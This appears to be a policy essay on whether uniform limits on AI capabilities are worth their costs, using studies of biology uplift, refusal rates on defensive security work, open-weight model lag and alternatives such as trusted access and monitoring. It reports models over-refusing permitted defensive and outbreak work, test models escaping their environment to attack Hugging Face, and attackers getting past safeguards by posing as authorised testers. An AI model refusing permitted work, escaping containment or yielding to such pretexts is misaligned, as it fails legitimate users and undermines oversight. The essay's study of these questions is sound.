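Two experiments have measured how much AI helps untrained people with dual-use biology, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

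In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

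The results are compatible, because laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot cannot easily teach. They suggest that in 2025 most untrained people with bad intentions would have failed at the laboratory work, whatever a model told them.

These results are reassuring about novices and older models. Both experiments used models from around mid-2025, and Anthropic's 2026 models are much better at biology. Trained people may also benefit more than novices, since they already have the manual skills. The five worrying biology cases in Anthropic's September report all involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). Neither experiment measured how much a model helps scientists.

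### What legitimate users lose

Defenders have gained a great deal from the same abilities. Cody reports that before the June shutdown, participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. That figure overstates the protection so far, because finding a vulnerability protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it.

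A published security fix can help attackers target users who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster discovery of flaws therefore helps defenders only if they also deliver updates faster.

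*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of how often models block defensive work. It uses 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and zero for reading logs. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students said they were authorised defenders and 11.6% when they did not. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too.

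Developers have changed their safeguards since 2024, so these rates are out of date, but they still show that an average can mislead. A health department whose staff mostly read logs and records would have thought the safeguards harmless, while its security team would have lost help with a large share of its most important work.

Such refusals hindered the victim of a real attack in July 2026 but did not restrain the attacker. OpenAI was testing models with their guardrails removed when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked leading US models to analyse the attack, but they declined, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, says that this delayed its response and that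 most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch in a crisis.

Smaller cases are more common and harder to count. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer asked Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in November 2026 to check the developer's own product for simple security problems. It found one with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the job with another model, GLM-5.3. Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on systems the customer owns.

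Even a limit only on exploit writing would hinder defenders somewhat. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it (InternetUA, *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). In biology, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

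### How soon attackers can download the same ability

AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured a lag of six to seven months in October using different tests. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

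On these estimates, M shrinks after about the first six months, while the false positives continue for as long as the limit is in place. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so six or seven months later would be October or November. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, published at the end of October, makes it hard to argue that only the restricted models can write serious exploits, though it does not prove that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

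But a downloadable substitute does not reduce M to zero at once. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Claude at the risk of detection, even though capable open-weight models were available. Some criminals evidently prefer the better or more convenient tool, so a limit on it still hinders them somewhat. That advantage may not last, since open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

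The lag also depends on how well developers guard their hosted models. In July the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open-weight Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A government that wants to preserve the lag may get more from better account security than from another filter on harmless coding requests.

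### Small losses and rare disasters

Most of the people protected by a limit on AI capabilities are civilians, although the debate often sets the state's security against civilians' convenience. A clerk who loses a minute when a safeguard wrongly blocks a harmless request may also be a patient at a hospital that an attacker would have shut down without the limit. The same clerk suffers if the limit prevents the hospital's security team from getting help during an attack.

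Ten thousand users who each lose a minute have not suffered anything like a death, and some philosophers deny that any number of minor annoyances can outweigh one. Governments make such comparisons anyway. US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million, which equals more than 2.6 million false positives at $5 each. This comparison is crude, but refusing to compare would justify any limit that might save one life. It would also ignore the lives a model might save by helping disease researchers during an outbreak.

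Averages become unreliable when nearly all the expected harm comes from one unlikely event, because nobody can estimate the chance of such an event to within a factor of ten. Suppose that 99 of the hundred harmful requests in the example would come to nothing, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 billion. The average harm is then $1,000 per request, and the classifier is worth having if false positives cost $5. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the average harm is $100 and the classifier is not worth having.

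Officials can still ask whether they could undo a mistake. A developer can relax an unnecessary filter within days, but nobody can recall published weights or a virus that has begun to spread. Officials can therefore reasonably be stricter about irreversible harms than the best estimate alone would suggest. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly.

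Taken too far, this reasoning would justify anything, because a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any loss, even if the disaster is very unlikely. A regulator should have to explain step by step how a model would help cause the disaster, and test those steps where it is safe to do so. Hong and colleagues did this for laboratory work, and their results were less alarming than those of the computer tests.

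### Who carries the burden

A limit harms some users more than others, even when the total loss looks small. A rule based on nationality burdens foreign users most, including some of the people who build the models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of technical staff at the leading US laboratories were born abroad.

Small firms and independent researchers have more trouble with vetting. techtipsy complained that Anthropic's programme required a passport or other identity document, several working days of waiting, and the loss of any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. A bank can give that paperwork to its compliance department, but a lone developer is more likely to give up or use a model with fewer safeguards.

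Limits on open-weight models hurt other groups. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most universities, startups and public-interest organisations will never be able to build leading models, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on commercial ones. A health department that must keep patient files on its own machines has a similar problem, because it cannot send them to a commercial model hosted elsewhere.

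Users who can switch to another model may do so. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. By 2026 they handled about 61% of usage among the top models. Price explains much of this growth, so the increase does not measure the effect of safeguards. But each legitimate user who switches because of safeguards leaves a product that the government can influence, and this does not raise M.

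### Alternatives to a uniform limit

Trusted access addresses the most expensive false positives. In the example, false positives cost $200 each and $2 million in total. If vetting removes nine-tenths of that cost, the classifier breaks even at an average harm of about $2,020 instead of $20,200. Trusted access therefore makes a limit for everyone else much easier to justify. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended this approach after the Hugging Face attack, calling for "controlled capability allocation" in place of uniform refusals.

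Its weakness is that an attacker can pretend to be a defender. Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing authorised tests. Identity checks would make that harder, but they would not stop a thief who uses a real customer's account. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report ran attacks for about three weeks with a stolen access key.

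Trusted access also has to work when people need it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. Security researchers told InternetUA that even after verification, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. A government that relies on trusted access could require developers to enrol hospitals in advance and to answer emergency applications within hours.

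A delayed release gives defenders time to use a model before attackers can, with little loss to a civilian user such as a records clerk. The benefit depends on what defenders finish in that time, and some are slow. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A delay that ends after software makers have written their fixes but before hospitals have installed them could even help attackers, because published fixes reveal where the flaws were.

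Monitoring leaves harmless users alone unless their activity looks suspicious. Stout argues that the companies providing access can usually prevent misuse most cheaply, because they see payments, account creation and patterns of requests. The September report supports his argument, since monitoring exposed campaigns made up largely of ordinary-looking tasks. But some victims had already lost their data by the time Anthropic acted. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what customers do, which is a real drawback for a department that handles patient files.

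Monitoring works well against attacks that take many steps, because the developer has many chances to notice them. It is much less useful when a single answer supplies the missing piece of a dangerous design, because the user still has the answer after the developer closes the account.

### When a uniform limit is still better

A uniform limit is the better choice when a single successful attack could do enormous and irreversible harm, few ordinary users need the ability, and attackers have no good substitute. Detailed help with making a virus more dangerous probably meets all three conditions on a public hosted model. A health department does not need it to summarise records, and vaccine researchers can apply for trusted access. The limit may be worth having even if it blocks a fairly large share of harmless requests in the narrow surrounding field, as long as the developer keeps everyday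 medical questions outside that field.

The argument for requiring a less capable model is even stronger before a model's weights are openly released, because no one can vet or monitor users afterwards and a delay only postpones the problem. Withholding the weights would still deprive universities and small organisations of a model they could run themselves, so a government should first have evidence that the ability in question is dangerous and that no comparable model can already be downloaded.

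A uniform limit on models' ability to find flaws in source code would probably do more harm than good, because programmers and defenders need that ability every day and attackers can get much of it from open-weight models. Account monitoring and faster patching are better uses of the effort.

Exploit writing falls between these cases. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, a limit on public hosted models was well justified because defenders needed time and the best downloadable models were well behind. By late October, an open-weight model could produce Firefox exploits for about the price of a laptop. To keep the limit after that, an official would need new evidence that hosted models still gave attackers capabilities that downloadable models did not.
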